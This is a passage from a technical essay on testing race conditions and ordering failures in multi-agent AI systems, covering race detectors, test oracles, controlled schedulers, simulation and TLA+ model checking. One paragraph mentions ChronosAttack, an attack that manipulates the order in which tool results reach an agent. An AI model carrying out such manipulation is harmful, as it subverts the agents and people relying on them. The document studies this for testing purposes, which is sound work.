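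In the canary case, A's list has the clock (1, 0) and its fix to geo has (2, 0). B's read of geo has (0, 1), and its creation of the canary has (0, 2). Neither (2, 0) nor (0, 1) is at least as large as the other in both positions, so the detector reports a race on geo's image. It also reports a race between A's list and B's creation of the canary.

The detector would report the same two races if A happened to finish before B began, as long as nothing had made B wait, so it can find the problem in a run that ended well. It could also flag the reordered database launch in LangGraph's ToolNode. The calls in one turn run as if on separate threads, so nothing forces "create the database" to finish before "switch on live traffic" starts, even when they happen to run in the right order.

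But the result depends on what counts as synchronisation. Suppose the calendar server takes a lock for each call, and the detector counts that lock as synchronisation. If two agents both check the room and then both book it, the lock puts all four calls in order, so the detector reports nothing even though the room has two bookings. If the detector counts only messages between agents, it flags the double booking, but it also flags two atomic additions to a balance, which give the right total in either order.

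Al Thokair and colleagues describe the method as free of false positives, which is true for data races. In many programming languages, a race between threads is itself a fault. Two unsynchronised tool calls are often acceptable, though, so for agents a reported race is a reason to investigate further.

### Why agents are harder to judge

An agent's read set is hard to record. *S-Bus* reports that a monitor of web traffic missed 74% of reads (95,022 of 128,622) by GPT-4o-mini agents on tasks derived from SWE-bench, confirming the figure that Lyu and colleagues cite. The share missed ranged from 51% to 84% across ten types of task.

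The figure counts a read whenever the model's output contains the exact name of a shared item, so it can include items the agent mentioned but didn't rely on, and miss items it relied on without naming. Many of the unseen reads were probably of text that the agent had fetched earlier and still had in its context. In a later test on the same workload, requests from the current step covered 44.3% of references, while a log kept for the whole session covered 99.8%. So a monitor that discards earlier steps misses most reads, but one that keeps them may miss few, though it would still miss files that an agent opens through the command line.

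Keeping everything creates the opposite problem, because the log then includes much that the agent no longer relies on. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents search entire repositories and list everything in a cluster. Asking the agent what it used doesn't solve this. In a check of 400 such cases in *S-Bus*, a human judge rejected 49% of the agents' claims to have used an item, and a language model rejected 32%.

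Random outputs are another difficulty. Two conventional programs can run in two serial orders, and each order usually gives one result, so there are usually at most two acceptable results. An agent may produce a different but equally good result each time it runs. If a concurrent run ends in a state that none of twenty serial runs produced, that state may be wrong, or it may be an acceptable result that the serial runs happened not to produce.

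Many conflicts also do no harm. In one *S-Bus* test, four agents each designed one part of a data pipeline while reading the other parts. Without a guard, 590 of 639 writes (92%) came from agents that had read an outdated version of another part. The study did not measure whether this made the designs worse. In a separate set of 600 runs in which agents also wrote to separate items, a language model judged all the results coherent, whether the agents had read current or outdated versions.

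### Three oracles compared

A tester can look for a cycle in the graph, compare the outcome with those of serial runs, or check invariants, which are handwritten conditions that every correct run must meet. The table applies all three to the same runs:

| Run | Graph cycle | Comparison with serial outcomes | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canary keeps the bad image | Caught | Caught | Caught by "the canary's image matches geo's" |
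| A sees the canary in its closing check and repairs it | False alarm | Passes | Passes |
| Two agents double-book a room, but the log lacks their checks | Missed | Caught | Caught by "one booking per hour" |
| The balance ends at 120 instead of 130 | Caught | Caught | Missed by "never below zero" |
| The agent books a flight for a date the user has already changed | Missed | Missed | Caught only by a rule that refers to time |
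| A correct report has new wording | Passes | False alarm | Passes |

In the real run, A saw the canary but left it alone. The second row supposes that A repaired it instead. The cluster would have ended up correct, but the graph would still have a cycle, because A's first list came before the canary and its closing check came after. A plain graph check would also flag CoAgent's successful run, in which B read geo's old image, received a notice and corrected the canary. Lyu and colleagues had to define a separate kind of equivalence so that such repairs count as correct.

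A run whose graph has no cycle is serializable, but a run with a cycle can also be serializable if agents overwrite values without reading them. Suppose A reads a ticket's priority, B sets it to "urgent", A sets it to "normal", and C sets it to "low". A must come before B because A read the old value, and B must come before A because A overwrote B's value, so the graph has a cycle. Yet if the agents ran one at a time in the order A, B, C, every agent would read the same values and the final priority would be the same, so the run is serializable.

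Comparing outcomes avoids both problems, but the tester must first produce the serial outcomes. Two agents have two serial orders, five have 120 and eight have 40,320. The comparison must also include effects outside the final state, such as emails, or a run that sends a customer the wrong message will pass. Ignoring differences in wording, identifiers and time stamps reduces false alarms. Collecting more serial runs also reduces them, but it can add wrong outcomes to the acceptable set. If one serial run in twenty leaves the canary on the bad image because of a reasoning mistake, the comparison will accept that outcome even when a race causes it.

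Invariants allow for different wording and don't need a log of every read. Lyu and colleagues used them for their ten pairs of tasks. The main weakness of invariants is that somebody has to think of them. Kingsbury and Alvaro add that each one typically covers only one pattern of activity. An invariant can also be too strict. For example, "Agent A has the room" fails in the serial order where B books first, even though that result is valid. Running the invariants on every serial order before the concurrent test exposes this mistake.

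For most agent tests, invariants are the best basis for the verdict, and the graph is best used to explain what went wrong. A cycle without a broken invariant may be harmless, or it may point to a condition that nobody wrote down. None of the three can measure quality that the task never specified. When *S-Bus* agents wrote to the same text in 180 runs, a language model found contradictions in 85.6% of the runs without a version check and in all of the runs with one. The check prevented lost updates, so the agents' contributions were kept even when they contradicted each other.

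### How many runs to compare

A single broken invariant shows that the agents can fail, but with a live model only a comparison of pass rates can show that the order of events was to blame. Suppose agents pass 95% of the time in serial order and 80% of the time when they run concurrently. The number of runs needed in each arm of the comparison is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

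Here p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.80, and p̄ is their average, 0.875. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The formula gives about 75 runs per arm. Since the concurrent runs have to do worse than every serial order, two agents need three arms (one concurrent and two serial), or about 225 runs.

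Ten runs per arm are far too few to detect a difference of this size. Even ten passes against six would not be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Lyu and colleagues ran ten trials for each pair and protocol, which was enough to show the drop to 13% without coordination, but not to tell whether CoAgent did slightly worse than serial execution on any particular pair.

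Smaller differences need many more runs. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 435 runs per arm. If the test leaves the timing to chance, even a fault that makes every overlapping run fail can have a tiny effect on the pass rate. With the 2.2% chance of overlap calculated earlier for a 6.51-second gap, such a fault lowers the pass rate only from 95% to about 93%, and detecting it takes roughly 2,000 runs per arm.

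## Controlling the order of events in a test

A test that leaves the timing to chance needs two thousand runs per arm. Controlling which agent moves next can avoid most of those runs. Testers of ordinary multithreaded programs have worked this way for more than twenty years, and three of their methods also work for agents with some changes.

### What load testing finds

The simplest way to look for these failures is load testing, running many agents at once and waiting for two of them to collide. This works well when the gap is long. If the gap is 5 milliseconds, as it might be inside a tool, 100 agents have only an 8% chance of an overlap in ten minutes by the earlier formula, and the tester pays for all 100 agents in every run.

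Adding load doesn't reliably add new orders either. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, ran six programs with known bugs a million times each under heavy load. In three of them, the bug never appeared. For one of those three, they also recorded the order in which pairs of events occurred. Heavy load produced no more than 20% of the 168 possible pair orderings, and further runs added no new ones. Agents could easily have the same problem. If one agent's first model call usually takes three seconds and the other's takes ten, a hundred runs may repeat much the same order.

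Load testing also can't reproduce a failure on demand. The log shows which order of events led to the failure, but the next run has different timing, and the model may answer differently.

### Limiting the number of forced switches

Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues (2008), in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, describe CHESS, a Microsoft tool that takes over the scheduling of a program's threads. (A Heisenbug is a bug that is very hard to reproduce.) CHESS runs one thread at a time. At each scheduling point, a moment at which a test can choose which activity moves next, it decides whether to continue with the same thread. It runs the same test again and again:

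1. It replays the choices from an earlier run up to some scheduling point and makes a different choice there.
2. From then on, it lets each thread run until the thread finishes or has to wait, and records which other threads could have moved.
3. When the test ends, it uses that record to pick the next order to try.

A nightly test of a Microsoft library failed after passing for many months. When the researchers reran it under the normal scheduler, it passed every time. CHESS found a deadlock after trying 6,737 orders of events, which took just over 20 seconds, and could then replay it immediately. Across eight systems, CHESS found 27 bugs. Of these, 25 were previously unknown, and 21 of those 25 had not shown up in months of stress testing.

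CHESS keeps the search manageable by first trying orders with few preemptions, which are forced switches away from a thread that could have continued. If the threads take k steps in total, the number of orders with c preemptions grows roughly as k^c, because the scheduler only chooses c places to interrupt and runs the steps between them without interruption. Musuvathi and colleagues reproduced very serious bugs with only two preemptions.

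With agents, a forced switch means holding back an agent whose next call is ready. If A fixes geo first in the canary case, the 15 orders of A's four calls and B's two divide up like this:

| Forced switches | Orders | Orders that leave the bad image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two orders with no forced switch are the serial ones. A tester who allows one switch has six orders to run, and two of them fail. In one of the failing orders, B makes both its calls between A's list and A's first fix. Lyu and colleagues measured this order on the live cluster.

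The saving is far greater in longer runs with two agents:

| Calls per agent | All orders | At most one forced switch | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 24 | 266 |
| 62 | About 1.5 × 10^36 | 124 | 7,566 |

The case for this limit is a little different for agents. A thread often runs many steps without interruption, but an agent pauses for inference after every call, so two real agents probably alternate constantly. The limit therefore excludes many orders that happen in practice. This usually does little harm, because only the order of conflicting calls matters, and an order with many switches often has the same result as one with few. In the canary case, for example, all eight failing orders fail in the same way.

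### Random priorities with a guarantee

The method that Burckhardt and colleagues propose, called PCT for "probabilistic concurrency testing", chooses orders at random but guarantees a minimum chance of finding a bug in each run. The guarantee depends on three numbers:

- n is the largest number of threads, or here agents and other activities, in the test.
- k is the largest number of steps they take in total.
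- d is the depth of the bug, the smallest number of ordering requirements that is enough to trigger it.

Sending live traffic to a database before creating it has depth 1. The canary failure has depth 2, because A must list the deployments before B creates the canary, and B must read geo's image before A fixes it. PCT works like this:

1. It gives each agent a random priority and reserves d − 1 priorities below all of these.
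2. It picks d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
3. It always runs the agent with the highest priority that is able to move. When an agent reaches a change point, PCT drops it to one of the reserved low priorities.

Each run then finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

A test exposes a bug of depth 1 if the agent that has to come late gets the lowest priority, which has probability 1/n for n agents. Each further ordering requirement needs a priority change point at the right step, which has probability 1/k for k steps.

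In the canary case n = 2, k = 6 and d = 2, so the guaranteed minimum chance of showing the failure in a run is 1/(2 × 6) = 1/12. The actual chance is 1/6, because one of the six possible change points causes the failure whether A or B starts with the higher priority. If A does, the run fails when A drops after its list. If B does, the run fails when B drops after its read. At a chance of 1/6 per run, 17 runs have a 95% chance of showing the failure, compared with 35 runs at the guaranteed minimum.

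Tossing a coin before every step would do better here, hitting the failure in half of all runs. PCT does better when one activity has to wait a long time. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, and the failure appears only if a subagent's report arrives after the last of them. A coin would have to come up the same way 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million runs. PCT produces the failure in half its runs, because the report only needs to have the lower priority.

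The guarantee is a worst case, and Burckhardt and colleagues measured much higher rates on the three programs where heavy load had found nothing:

| Program | Heavy load, a million runs | PCT, guaranteed | PCT, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pbzip2, a file compressor | 0 | 0.01% | 70% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Dryad, a distributed execution engine | 0 | 0.002% | 16% |

The guarantee is weaker for agents, for two reasons. First, k depends on how many calls the model makes, which nobody knows in advance. Burckhardt and colleagues had a mild form of this problem and used the count from the previous run as an estimate. Second, the proof assumes that the bad order always triggers the bug. If a live model made the harmful call in only half the runs with that order, the canary's guarantee would fall from 1/12 to about 1/24.

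### Skipping orders that make no difference

The third method avoids running more than one of the orders that must have the same result. Two steps are independent if neither can make the other possible or impossible and both orders leave the same state. Two reads of the same file are independent, and so are writes to different files. Swapping two neighbouring independent steps doesn't change the result, so orders that differ only by such swaps form a class, and one run per class is enough.

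The hard part is finding out which steps are independent. Older methods analysed the program's code in advance and had to assume a conflict wherever they couldn't rule one out. Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic Partial-Order Reduction for Model Checking Software*, instead run the program once in an arbitrary order and check what data each step accessed. Where two steps conflicted and nothing had forced their order, the search goes back to just before the first step and runs the other thread first. In one of their examples, several threads insert entries into a shared table. Analysing the code can't show which slots they will use, so every order seems to matter. When the program runs with up to 11 threads, no two use the same slot, so the dynamic method stops after one run.

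This suits agents, since nobody can reliably predict an agent's calls from its prompt. Applied to the canary case, the search goes like this:

1. It runs A first and then B. The canary gets the good image. A's fix to geo conflicts with B's read of geo, so the search goes back to just before the fix and lets B move.
2. B now reads the bad image, and the canary keeps it. The search also finds that A's list conflicts with B's creation of the canary, so it goes back to just before the list and lets B move.
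3. B finishes before A starts. A finds four bad deployments and fixes them all.

| Class | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes geo before B reads it | 6 | Good image |
| B reads geo before the fix and creates the canary after A's list | 8 | Bad image |
| B creates the canary before A's list | 1 | Good image |

Three runs therefore cover all 15 orders. The basic algorithm may repeat a class, but combining it with an older technique called sleep sets, as Flanagan and Godefroid suggest, removes the repetition here. They prove that the search finds every deadlock and every violated assertion in deterministic programs that always terminate. Neither CHESS with a limit on switches nor PCT guarantees this.

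The result depends on how precisely and completely the log records what each call touched. If the log records only "read the cluster" or "changed the cluster", the canary has 11 classes instead of three, which adds unnecessary runs but doesn't cause the search to miss any failures. An incomplete record is worse because two conflicting steps can look independent, and the search may then skip an order that fails.

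### A scheduler for agents

A controlled test of agents needs a scheduler between the agents and everything they interact with. It would have four kinds of scheduling point:

- A tool call, before it executes.
- A returned result, before it enters the agent's context.
- A user message, before the agent sees it.
- An environment update, such as a price rise, a page change or the late effect of an earlier request.

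The scheduler could work as follows:

1. It restores the calendar, cluster or files to the starting state.
2. It lets each agent run until the agent requests a tool call, and holds the call instead of executing it.
3. Once every agent has a call waiting, needs a result or has finished, the scheduler lists the events that could happen next. It has to wait for the slowest agent, or else speed would decide the order again.
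4. It picks one event by any of the three methods, carries it out and logs what it read or changed.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until nothing is left, then checks the invariants, such as "the canary's image matches geo's".

Results need their own scheduling points because a call's effect and its reply can happen at different times, as when a payment goes through after a timeout. These extra points add orders but little work. Counting each result as an event gives the canary case 12 events and 495 orders, but still only three classes, because a result's arrival affects only the agent that receives it. With PCT, it is best to leave steps that affect only one agent out of k, much as Burckhardt and colleagues counted only the operations through which threads coordinate.

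In the ticket purchase, the agent takes two steps, the look and the purchase, and the environment update is a separate activity with one step, the price jump. Of the three possible orders, only the one with the jump between the look and the purchase fails. With n = 2, k = 3 and d = 2, PCT guarantees at least a 1/6 chance of finding the failure in each run, and the exact chance here is also 1/6.

The scheduler can produce some orders that could never happen in reality. CHESS treats a timer as ready to fire as soon as the program sets it, because ordinary programs rarely depend on exact timing to be correct. Agents' tasks sometimes depend on it, though. An idempotency key that lasts 24 hours can't expire between two calls a few seconds apart, so the tester has to rule out orders in which it does, or use simulated time.

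### Reusing the model's answers

Each run starts again from the beginning, but the agents don't have to generate everything again, which would take a lot of compute. Because an agent acts only on its context, the scheduler can return the output it recorded in an earlier run as long as the context is the same. Once the agent reads something different, it needs fresh inference.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that detects this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of the entire request to the model, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. If the hash matches that of a recorded request, the system returns the recorded response. Otherwise, it can query the model. Time stamps and random identifiers would prevent a match even when nothing important had changed, so the test has to keep them constant.

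Other recent tools have similar replay features. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays some parts of a recorded run and executes the rest live with new code. Recording added a negligible 23 microseconds to each model or tool call, although the six test cases used simulated model calls. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores a run from its log up to a chosen point, puts the files back as they were, and makes a real model call only at that point. These tools replay a run to test a code change or recover from a mistake. To explore different orders, a scheduler would have to keep the recorded outputs while rearranging the events.

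Recording is necessary even at temperature 0, because hosted models' outputs still vary. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this partly to how the provider groups requests, which affects the arithmetic, and notes that some current models may not accept a temperature setting. It found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time.

Reusing recorded model outputs also makes the comparison between orders fairer. If two runs share every model output until one agent reads something different, the order of events must have caused that first difference. The outputs after that point are fresh samples, so a single failure may be due to chance, and the tester should repeat that part several times. The shared part is also only one sample, and a different recording might lead the agents to make other calls.

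### What each order costs

Suppose an agent makes one call per turn, m calls in all, and then a final message. If its j-th call is the first to return something new, the number of fresh model outputs is

m − j + 1

The three canary runs would then need the following, where B's new reading in the second run affects only B, and A's longer list in the third affects only A:

| Run | Model outputs | Reused | Fresh |
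|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B reads before the fix and creates after the list | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| B first, then A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 15 |

With reuse, running all 15 orders would also take only 15 fresh outputs instead of 121, because orders in the same class give the agents the same contexts. Skipping the redundant orders therefore saves no further inference, but it does save tool calls and cluster resets, and the resets can be slow.

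Suppose two agents make 20 calls each and each model output takes five seconds. If one agent reads something new at its tenth call and the other is unaffected, the run needs 11 fresh outputs, or about 55 seconds of inference. The 40 orders with at most one forced switch would take about 37 minutes if run one after another. Trying 6,737 orders, as CHESS did in 20 seconds, would take more than four days. Agents tend to read early, so the first difference may well come before the halfway point and require more fresh outputs, and one agent's changed behavior can change what the other reads. But many orders share contexts, and separate copies of the environment can run in parallel, both of which save time. Testing tens or hundreds of orders seems realistic for most teams, so choosing them well matters much more than it does for threads.

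### What the scheduler would expose and what it would miss

| Failure | What the test has to control | Would it show? |
|---|---|---|
| Double booking, the canary | The order of the agents' tool calls | Yes |
| A price or page changes before the agent acts | Environment updates | Yes |
| An agent relies on stale context | User messages, other writers' edits, subagents' reports | Yes, if the oracle refers to time |
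| The calls of one turn take effect in the wrong order | When each call takes effect | Yes |
| A payment goes through after the agent has looked for it | The effect and the reply, as separate events | Yes, if the mock service separates them |
| "Add 10" and "add 20" lose an update | Steps inside the tool | No |

The last row is the main blind spot, because a scheduler that executes one tool call at a time makes every tool atomic during the test. "Add 10" and "add 20" each read and write the balance without interruption, so the balance is 130 in either order and the test misses the fault. To expose it, the tester must add scheduling points at the tool's own database requests, or test the tool's code separately with a concurrency tester such as CHESS. Musuvathi and colleagues accepted a similar loss when they configured CHESS not to interrupt libraries they assumed to be safe.

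The same applies to guards. The browser guard described earlier leaves 0.13 seconds between its check and the click. The scheduler can put a page change in that gap only if it treats the check and the click as separate steps.

A test that uses such a scheduler would also miss faults in any part of the harness that the scheduler replaces. LangGraph's ToolNode gave the user's answer to the wrong paused tool because of a fault in its own handling of parallel calls, and a test that substitutes its own dispatcher would never run that code. The scheduler also can't release events that the tester leaves out, so if "an administrator revokes the permission" isn't listed among the environment updates, no order will contain it.

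### Partial forms already in use

Two of the benchmarks described earlier control part of the order. DynWeb, by Jiang and colleagues, changes its synthetic pages on fixed timers. The timers make the change repeatable, but they aren't tied to the agent's progress, so a much faster agent could act before the change, and a much slower one could first look at the page after it. Async-RBench, by Zeng and colleagues, avoids this by tying the release of each report to the task's progress. It controls when reports arrive but not the order of the subagents' tool calls. Both benchmarks test the order their designers chose for each case and don't search for others.

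As of 5 December 2026, no published tool appears to systematically explore the possible orders of live agents' tool calls. Huo and colleagues observe that current testing frameworks offer limited support even for controlling or replaying the random parts of a run. Khan used a model checker to explore interleavings, but in a small formal model, not in running agents.

The nearest published work is probably *ChronosAttack* (2026), in which an attacker changes the order in which tool results reach an agent. It separates the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs much as Ren and colleagues did, and measures how far an order departs from the natural one by counting the pairs of results that arrive in reverse order. It covers the order in which one agent receives information, whereas the canary case depends on how one agent's reads and writes interleave with another's.

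*Repair or Resample?* (2026) presents SymTrace, a tool that records the exact order of events in a multi-agent run and uses it during replay to match each event with its record. The system's own scheduler still schedules the events, however. Tools that test agents with many generated inputs vary the inputs, not the order of events. *ToFu* (2026) generates inputs for one tool at a time and leaves sequences of calls and multi-agent systems to future work.

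### Agents that schedule threads

*REINS*, from October 2026, does the reverse by using AI agents to find concurrency bugs in ordinary multithreaded programs. An agent studies the code and a record of which threads accessed which variables, then suggests what might go wrong. It writes a short plan specifying the order of certain events and the values that certain variables must have when they occur. A scheduler enforces the plan and makes all other scheduling choices at random. If the bug doesn't appear, the result shows whether the planned order failed to occur or occurred without causing a failure, and the agent revises its idea.

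One REINS example comes from Firefox's JavaScript engine, where one thread can overwrite a safety flag with an outdated value, which switches off a memory check. The plan needs only four events in the right order and one condition on the flag, although a run may contain thousands of scheduling points. On the largest of three benchmarks, REINS found 38 more bugs than the best competing method in the same time. It also found six previously unknown bugs in two real projects, and developers have confirmed three of them.

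The same approach might work for tool calls, since the canary failure needs a plan with only two ordering requirements, and an agent could plausibly guess them from the two task descriptions. But REINS looks for crashes, failed assertions and hangs. It doesn't yet handle silent errors like the canary's, in which the program ends normally with a wrong result.

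## Simulation and formal models

A scheduler that chooses the next event doesn't model how long anything takes. It can delay a payment until after the agent's check, but it can't show whether waiting five minutes before a retry is long enough. A simulator adds time, delays and failures to the test. Model checking instead replaces the real agents with a short mathematical description, and a program then searches every behavior the description allows.

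### A whole cluster in one process

FoundationDB is an open-source database that spreads its data over many machines. Its developers built a simulator before they built the database, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues explain in *FoundationDB* (2021), and they test every new feature in it. The project's own documentation, FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*, describes the method:

1. All the cluster's machines run inside one single-threaded process, so only one thing happens at a time.
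2. The simulator supplies the clock. Ten seconds in the life of the cluster take about one second to simulate.
3. Simulated disks and a simulated network replace the real ones. Disks can fill up and messages can arrive late.
4. The simulator injects faults, such as broken connections, slow machines and reboots.
5. A random number generator makes the random choices. Its starting value, the seed, determines every number it produces, so the same seed gives the same run.

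To reproduce a failure, however rare, a developer needs only the seed and the same version of the code. The developer can then add logging and replay the failure.

One test arranges entries in the database in a ring. Transactions keep changing the entries in ways that should preserve the ring, so a broken ring means two transactions interfered with each other. The developers also competed to design the faults that found the hardest bugs most easily. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", blocks the network connections of a random group of machines one by one, then unblocks them one by one in random order. A test of agents could delay tool results and subagents' reports in the same way.

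Jepsen injects faults into a real cluster instead of a simulated one. This tests the software that customers install, including parts that a simulator would replace, but the tests run in real time. According to the simulation guide for sled, an embedded database, a single Jepsen test can take five minutes, while a simulator can complete thousands of runs per second. Jepsen also doesn't control the timing inside the cluster, so a second run may not reproduce a failure. According to the data-streaming company WarpStream, Jepsen's author Kyle Kingsbury declined to test FoundationDB because its simulator already tested it harder than Jepsen could.

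### What a simulator for agents needs

| Part | What it has to do | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Take effect and reply at separate times, and sometimes lose the reply | A payment goes through twice |
| Reads | Sometimes return data from a copy that lags behind | An agent resends an email it can't yet see in the Sent folder |
| Clock | Keep running while the model thinks | A ticket price rises between the look and the purchase |
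| Other writers | Change data on their own schedule | An agent quotes an old shipping threshold |

The simulated clock needs the most care because, if it stops while the simulator waits for a live model, every answer seems instant and no price can change in the meantime. The simulator therefore has to give each answer a thinking time and deliver it only after that much simulated time has passed. The seed should determine the thinking time, for example within the 3 to 13 seconds that Xu measured for a desktop agent. Using the provider's actual response time would make the run unrepeatable.

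A simulation can test long waits in very little time. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a simulator that skips the idle time between events. In such a simulator, testing a payment that arrives after two hours takes no longer than testing one that arrives after two seconds.

Realistic delays alone can make a failure too rare to find. In the $1,200 payment example, the agent looks for the payment 35 seconds after requesting it, and pays twice if the first payment goes through later than that. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 seconds. The chance of a double payment is then

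e^(−35/5) ≈ 0.09%

and it takes about 3,300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the simulator instead gives one request in ten a delay of 90 seconds, 29 runs are enough. The results then show that the agent can pay twice, but not how often it would do so in practice. Huo and colleagues observe that current agent frameworks rarely let testers inject faults of this kind.

The model's outputs can come from a recording, a script or a live model. Recorded outputs are free, but usable only until the agent's context changes. Scripted outputs help test the harness, because the tester can write any reply, including a malformed one. Only a live model shows how the agent reacts to something new. To reproduce a failure that occurred with a live model, the tester needs the model's recorded outputs as well as the seed.

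### One developer's harness tests

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of Joshi's own desktop harness that use some of these parts. A scripted model and a fake clock let minutes of retries run in milliseconds. Three runs of the same test must produce identical records, byte for byte. Common causes of differences include parallel results saved in the order they finished, file paths that vary between machines, and dates that differ between time zones around midnight. Joshi also plants small mistakes in a copy of the code, such as one retry too many, to check that the tests detect them.

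The space-flight simulator checks for repeatability with less work, by drawing one last random number at the end of each run. If two runs with the same seed end with different numbers, the seed doesn't control everything in the simulation. The project's checks found one such violation, in December 2023.

Joshi also ran the harness in real time, through a relay that could delay, cut or refuse its requests to a real model provider. When the relay answered every request with an overload error, the harness sent 18 requests over more than four minutes, while the screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10". Running in real time matters because, in another case, a fake clock had hidden a real wait from the tests. The relay only disrupts the connection to the model. No other writer changes what the agent has read, so these runs don't test for stale context or lost updates.

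### Replaying recorded steps after a crash

Durable-execution engines such as Temporal and Azure Durable Functions already replay recorded steps in production, so that long workflows can survive crashes. After a crash, the engine reruns the workflow's code from the beginning. When the code reaches a step that finished before the crash, the engine returns the recorded result instead of running the step again. Normal execution resumes at the first step without a record.

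This works only if the code between the steps makes the same choices every time. A model call can vary, so it has to be a recorded step. A restarted agent then continues with its old plan instead of generating a new one. In Temporal, the restriction applies to the workflow code around the recorded steps. The steps themselves, called activities, may vary, contrary to Khan's statement that these engines forbid non-deterministic "activity bodies".

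Recording doesn't establish whether an unconfirmed payment went through. The engine will repeat the payment step if it crashes after the payment but before recording it, so the payment still needs an idempotency key.

### Searching every reachable state

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called TLC searches for a state that breaks a given rule. For the two agents that want the same room, a state consists of the number of bookings and each agent's progress. Each agent has either not started, seen that the room is free, seen that it is busy, or finished.

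TLC begins with the starting state, applies every possible step, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. The room example has 12 reachable states, one of which has two bookings. This is a shortest path to it:

| State | Agent A | Agent B | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not started | Not started | 0 |
| 2 | Saw a free room | Not started | 0 |
| 3 | Saw a free room | Saw a free room | 0 |
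| 4 | Finished | Saw a free room | 1 |
| 5 | Finished | Finished | 2 |

If the calendar books the room only if it is still free, there are 11 reachable states and none has two bookings. Because the search covers every reachable state, this proves that two agents following the description can't double-book the room.

Different orders often lead to the same state, so there can be far fewer states than orders. If two agents make 12 calls each, the calls can happen in 2,704,156 orders, but those orders pass through only 13 × 13 = 169 states if the calls don't affect each other or anything else.

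Shared data and recorded histories make the number of states grow quickly. One of Khan's searches, with two agents, one memory cell and up to three operations, covered 9.3 million states in 38 seconds. With three agents and six operations, the search passed 150 million states and hadn't finished after ten minutes.

None of these searches requires a language model, because the description lets an agent write any value from a small set and TLC tries every value.

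### Four anomalies and their guards

Khan's paper, from June 2026, defines four anomalies for agents that share a memory and a list of tools. TLC found an example of each with at most two agents, two memory cells and four of the read-generate-write operations described earlier:

| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent commits work that relied on the old value |
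| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool, someone removes the tool, and the agent calls it anyway |
| Causal cascade | An agent uses another agent's result, the system withdraws that result, and the first agent's work remains |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's writes take effect in a different order from the one it intended |

Reordering can happen with only one agent, as in LangGraph's ToolNode. Each example also applies to larger systems, because the extra agents can do nothing. But if a search with two agents finds no failure, a third agent may still cause one.

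A causal cascade doesn't always depend on interleaving. In one of Khan's tests, a planner writes a plan, an executor acts on it, and a supervisor then withdraws the plan. These steps run one after another, so a sequential test can expose the failure.

TLC also showed that a guard is insufficient if it only ensures that every read returns the current value. After exploring 1,934 states, it found a run in which one agent reads the current value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then commits its work. The guard therefore has to check the value again when the agent writes.

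Khan also wrote detectors that look for the anomalies in a recorded history, and proved them correct with Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Three of them report an anomaly exactly when the history meets the definition. The fourth looks for cascades in logs that don't record withdrawals, so it flags any value that no recorded write produced. It catches every cascade that leaves a surviving reader of the withdrawn value, but also raises false alarms about unlogged initial values.

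For cascades, reordering and phantom tools, Khan compared guarded and unguarded programs in deliberately difficult scenarios. The unguarded version failed in 1,000 of 1,000 runs, and the guarded version in none. These results add little to the proofs, because the scenarios force the unguarded version to fail. In the cascade test, for example, the program always withdraws the first result, and the unguarded version never removes the work that relied on it.

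A less artificial test used three real models. Across 600 sessions, supervisors withdrew the plan 120 times. The unguarded version left the executor's work in place every time, while the guarded version always removed it. The frequency of withdrawals depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never withdrew a plan, while Llama 3.2 did so in 44.5% of its sessions.

The proofs also revealed a gap in one of the guards against stale generation. To save work, this guard skips its check when an operation writes nothing, so the proof holds only if every operation writes something. In 3 of 100 live sessions, an agent read a ticket and passed the task on without writing anything, and the guard did not detect that the agent's information was out of date.

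One independent researcher did all of this work. Anyone can rerun the computer-checked proofs, so readers don't have to rely on the author's reputation, but rerunning them doesn't show whether the definitions describe real agents well.

### If the model's output is random

Khan assumes that each model call is deterministic, but real models can give different outputs for the same input. An agent that made a decision after reading an old value might have made the same decision with the new value, and might have made a different one with the old value on another try. The fact that the value changed therefore doesn't prove that the change affected the decision.

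Khan accepts this objection but replies that the proofs never use the assumption, because they apply to recorded histories, whatever values the agents wrote. This reply is convincing for the guards, because a guard rejects a write whose inputs have changed regardless of how the model generated the text.

The assumption matters only for the further claim that an anomaly changed an agent's decision. Khan measured whether it did, and found that this depended on the agent's role, as in the earlier example of the reviewer and the editor. A run without anomalies doesn't show that the next run will have none, since the model may make different calls.

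The probability that a changed value leads to a different decision can be estimated by running the same prompt k times with the new value. Khan assumes, without proving it, that 100 runs are enough to get within 10 percentage points. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of ε or more to

2e^(−2kε²)

With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case limit is 27%, and lowering it to 5% takes 185 runs. But the usual normal approximation puts the chance at about 5% or less with 100 runs, so the assumption is reasonable in practice.

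### What the proofs leave out

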